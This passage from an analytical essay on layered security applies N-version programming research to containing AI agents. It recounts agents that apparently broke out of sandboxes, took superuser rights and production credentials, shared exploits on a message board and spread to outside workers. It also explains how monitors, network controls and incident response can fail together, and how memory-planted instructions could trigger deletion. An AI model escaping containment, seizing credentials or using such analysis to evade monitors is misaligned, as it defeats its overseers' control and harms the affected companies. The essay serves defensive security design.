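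### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Engineers faced the same problem with N-version programming, in which programmers separately write versions of the same program, all the versions run side by side, and the majority answer is used. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities, who were told not to discuss the work with each other, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it ran on a million more.

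The programs were very reliable, and six of them never failed. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 127 times, based on their individual failure rates. This happened 1,255 times, and on two tests eight programs failed together.

The common faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both universities, so studying at the same university doesn't explain them. Programmers tended to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case.

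Having several versions still reduced failures. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that single versions failed on about 700 tests in a million and groups of three on about 40. If failures had been independent, groups of three would have been expected to fail on about one. Supporters of N-version programming had blamed the students' development methods. Knight and Leveson replied that a NASA-led study using methods close to the critics' own had also rejected independence.

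Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They tested 48 programs from five harnesses, written in three languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68 per cent of the possible groups of three never failed.

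Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. They used the same specification as Knight and Leveson, who did not consider it responsible for the common faults in their own experiment. The equivalent in security would be a written access policy that several controls enforce. If the policy wrongly lists a destination as safe, every control that follows it will let the traffic through.

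### How far the result carries over to security

Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend even to other programs. The program versions they tested all did the same job, whereas a virtual machine and a network filter do different jobs, so there are fewer ways for them to share a flaw. They also tested the versions on random inputs, while an attacker chooses what to try.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, apply the reliability research to attacks. Suppose that two monitors, A and B, miss a fraction Q_A and Q_B of attacks on average. Then

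P(both miss the next attack) = Q_A × Q_B + covariance

The covariance is positive if A and B tend to miss the same attacks. It can be positive even if the monitors share no software, because some attacks are harder to detect.

Suppose half of all attacks are disguised, and each of two monitors catches every plain attack but misses 20 per cent of the disguised ones. Each monitor then misses 10 per cent of attacks overall. Multiplying these averages suggests that both will miss the same attack 1 per cent of the time. The true figure is 2 per cent, because both miss 4 per cent of the disguised half. If the second monitor instead missed only plain attacks, the two would never miss the same attack, which is better than if they failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini use the term "tailored diversity" for designing each layer to be strongest against the threats most likely to get past the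 others.

An attacker who discovers the weakness will use only disguised attacks, and the share of attacks that get past both monitors then rises to 4 per cent. A single average is therefore a poor guide, and Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring detection separately for each category of attack.

How much independence separate sites provide depends on the attack. The internet's name-lookup system, for example, has 13 root servers. Physically attacking every site takes nearly 13 times the effort of attacking one, and so does guessing a different password for each server. But if all the servers have the same software flaw, attacking 13 takes little more work than attacking one.

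Testing can reveal dependence but is a poor way to rule it out. To be 95 per cent confident that three layers fail together less than once in a thousand attacks, a company would need to test about 3,000 representative attacks without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence for life-critical software, where the tolerable failure rates are far lower. In security, there is the further problem that nobody knows which attacks are representative. A company can learn more by listing the accounts, services and suppliers that each layer depends on and looking for any that appear under more than one layer.

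### Repeated attempts and shared progress

Roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board in July. If each made one attempt to get through every layer, with an independent 0.1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70 per cent.

The agents are more likely to find a way out if they share what they learn. Suppose only one of a thousand possible routes is open. Agents that guess at random will often repeat one another's failures, so they have a 70 per cent chance of finding the open route in 1,200 guesses. If they share a record of failed routes and never retry them, they are certain to find it within 1,000.

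Agents can get through layered defences in far fewer attempts if they share their successes. Suppose that each of three layers fails against one attempt in ten. An agent that starts from the first layer each time gets through all three about once in 1,000 attempts. But if the first agent past a layer leaves behind a working credential or exploit, the others can start from the next layer. The group then needs an average of ten attempts per layer, or 30 in total. After 100 attempts, the group has a 99.8 per cent chance of having got through all three layers, compared with about 10 per cent for agents that always start again.

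OpenAI writes that a group of agents facing independent controls must "simultaneously circumvent" all of them. The agents in June and July did not have to circumvent them all at once, because they could pass tools and credentials from one stage to the next. The failure probabilities of separate layers multiply only if defenders undo each success before the attacker can build on it.

A blocked attack can show defenders that an earlier layer has failed and needs to be reset. When OpenAI's outbound controls stopped an agent on 9 July, the agent already had superuser rights in the virtual machine around its sandbox. If responders had immediately destroyed that machine and replaced its credentials, the next agent would have had to start again. OpenAI's new design generates alerts for attempts to get around the network restrictions, including unsuccessful ones.

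A long run of failed attempts may suggest that a boundary has no flaw, but it is weaker evidence if every agent tried the same thing.

### The controls OpenAI announced in August 2026

OpenAI described its new defences in the technical report and in a post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Some of the defences add a layer, some remove a shared cause of failure, and others only strengthen an existing layer.

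| Control | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted code | a layer between the code and the host |
| Network restrictions at the sandbox and again at the cluster | two layers, if different accounts and software control them |
| Workloads cannot change their own network boundaries | no new layer, but one compromise can no longer remove several |
| Supporting services hardened, isolated or replaced | fewer failures, and fewer shared causes where a service disappears |
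| Monitoring of the models' reasoning and actions | a layer that works differently from the network controls |
| Decoys that trigger an alert when something touches them | a second means of detection |
| Repeated attacks by OpenAI's own models | a test of the other layers |

The separate network restrictions are the clearest attempt to make the layers independent. If an agent takes over its sandbox, the cluster's firewall can still block its connections. The rule that workloads can't alter their own boundaries matters just as much, because the agents that gained administrator rights on 19 July could create new public entry points to OpenAI's network. Both measures would fail together if an attacker gained control of the system that manages all the firewalls. OpenAI calls the layers independent but does not describe the accounts that control them.

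The August design also kept a service that supplied cached web content. High-risk workloads could use it for particular tasks, and other workloads could sometimes use it to fetch live pages. If both groups used the same installation, it was a shared cause of failure, much like the package server. OpenAI's October move to saved pages reduces this risk for its most advanced models.

OpenAI's monitoring works in stages. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's reasoning, its tool calls and the order of events. The monitoring requires an estimated 20 per cent extra computing power, and it adds a layer that can detect an attack through an unknown flaw, which a firewall rule may not cover.

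Monitoring still depends on complete logs and on people who respond. The pilot review by METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. If the attacker, the monitor and the model that tests the defences are from the same model family, they may overlook the same things. The failures of a monitor from another developer, or of a simple rule about which connections a job should make, would probably be less correlated with those of the model being watched.

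OpenAI says the network controls should prevent any single compromise of a workload or supporting service from opening a path to the internet. This is a sensible minimum, but it does not require the layers to fail independently. In July, agents combined several flaws and credentials, so a defence against them has to withstand more than one failure.

### Which attackers should the layers stop?

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels according to which attackers a system could probably keep from stealing a model's weights.

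| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | amateurs |
| 2 | professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | ordinary operations by leading state-level organisations |
| 5 | the highest-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations |

The levels rate the whole system, so a company can't reach a higher one just by adding controls. A state might recruit an administrator whose password a criminal group may be unable to obtain. A shared cause of failure that is tolerable at level 2 could therefore disqualify a system from level 5.

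OpenAI's August post doesn't claim to meet any of RAND's levels, and its controls address more than the theft of weights. An agent under test starts inside the outer defences, as an insider does, and it can harm other companies without taking any weights. RAND also describes attackers partly by how many experts and how much time and money they have, and hundreds of agents working in parallel for a few days are hard to place on that scale. A developer needs RAND's levels for theft, and a separate target for limiting what its own agents could do if they tried to get past their boundaries.

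Outside reviewers could look for common causes of failure that a company's own staff miss. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings about the July incident and help identify improvements, while METR and Redwood studied the agents' behaviour. Neither assignment was to measure how often the new layers fail together. NIST's 2026 project on agent identity covers credentials and delegation but doesn't yet offer a test for joint failures.

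### Response as a layer

When prevention fails, people can still limit the harm if they act quickly enough. They have to satisfy the following condition:

time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time until serious harm

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes before they should pause a suspicious run, so a response can take an hour, not counting any time before the activity is detected.

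The July breach provides a rough test of that target. After their first command on a Hugging Face worker, the agents took almost two hours to spread to several workers, and the whole spread took under 13 hours. A response that began at once and took an hour would have stopped them before they reached several workers. But it would have been too slow to contain the first stolen production credential, which was on the agents' message board within half an hour of the theft. Stopping one agent after an hour would have left many others with copies of the credential.

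The response fails if detection, decision or stopping fails, so these are not three layers. If each works nine times in ten, independently, the response works 73 per cent of the time. On 27 June, staff received an alert but decided to let the run continue. On 20 September, the detection worked but the automatic stop did not.

SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* describes the pause as a requirement, but OpenAI says only that teams are "expected" to pause, which leaves some room for the kind of judgement that went wrong in June. OpenAI is also building a system to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers an alert, and it plans to specify who may stop a run. Automatic stops will interrupt some harmless work, but this usually matters little when staff can restart the test the next day.

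### Keeping recovery outside the compartment

An incident response also fails if the attacker controls the tools it needs. The controls for stopping a workload, revoking its credentials and restoring its data therefore have to be outside the compartment they protect. Jarmak warns that a recovery procedure can pass its tests and still depend on credentials that would make it fail if they were compromised. A test that starts with a crash won't reveal this dependence, because the credentials are still secure.

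Matsuoka describes a hypothetical company that uses the same agent for programming and cloud administration. Hostile instructions lie dormant in the agents' shared memory until an email activates them and tells the agents to delete everything they can reach. If the agents can also change the backups, restoring the data may fail. Even an intact backup may contain the hostile memory and start the problem again.

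Inside OpenAI, the July agents obtained tokens associated with the services that manage its secrets, cloud identities and automated software builds. Responders may need all of these services to replace credentials and rebuild systems. At Hugging Face, the agents took credentials for the company's messaging platform. An attacker with such access might be able to read the responders' plans, so responders need another way to communicate.

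A company can check its arrangements by assuming that an attacker has the most powerful credential in the compartment. If that credential could delete the backups, silence the alarm or cancel a shutdown, the means of recovery are still inside the compartment. Moving them out may require a separate cloud account with different administrators, backups that nobody can alter for a fixed period, and a network switch that the workload's control panel can't operate.

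The outside controls then become valuable targets. An account that can stop every workload could let an attacker shut down the whole company. That account should be able to stop workloads but not read their data or start new code. Responders can restore service with a different account and a second person's approval.

### Can another layer make things worse?

Every control adds software that someone could attack, and that software often needs broad access to do its job. An attacker who compromises a monitoring program with administrator rights on every machine could take control of all the machines at once. Knight and Leveson note that even in hardware, redundancy can reduce reliability because it adds components that can fail.

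The three layers in the earlier example fail together one time in 93. Adding a fourth, fully independent layer that fails one time in ten would improve this to about one in 930. But if the fourth layer's software also has a 1 per cent chance of giving the attacker a way past all the layers, the figure becomes about one in 90, slightly worse than with three layers. In this example, the extra layer is worth having only if that chance is just under 1 per cent or lower.

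This is a reason to restrict what each layer can do, rather than to use fewer layers. A monitor can often work from copies of the logs, without permission to change the machines that produced them. A filter may need only permission to drop traffic. An attacker who took over either one could stop the company from seeing what is happening or interrupt its work, but could not use it to enter the other systems. Removing software can also help. When OpenAI took the package server out of the research environment, it removed both a target and a shared cause of failure.

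Layers also slow work down, and engineers may respond by asking for exceptions that weaken them. Littlewood and Strigini list false alarms, running costs and ownership costs among the drawbacks of adding another detector. OpenAI limits the delay by requiring its strictest safeguards only for Astra models, its other hacking models and cyber-related work, and by moving safety research to the new environments first. An agent that formats documents without credentials or a network connection doesn't need the same defences as one that searches for software flaws, unless the two share a machine or a service.
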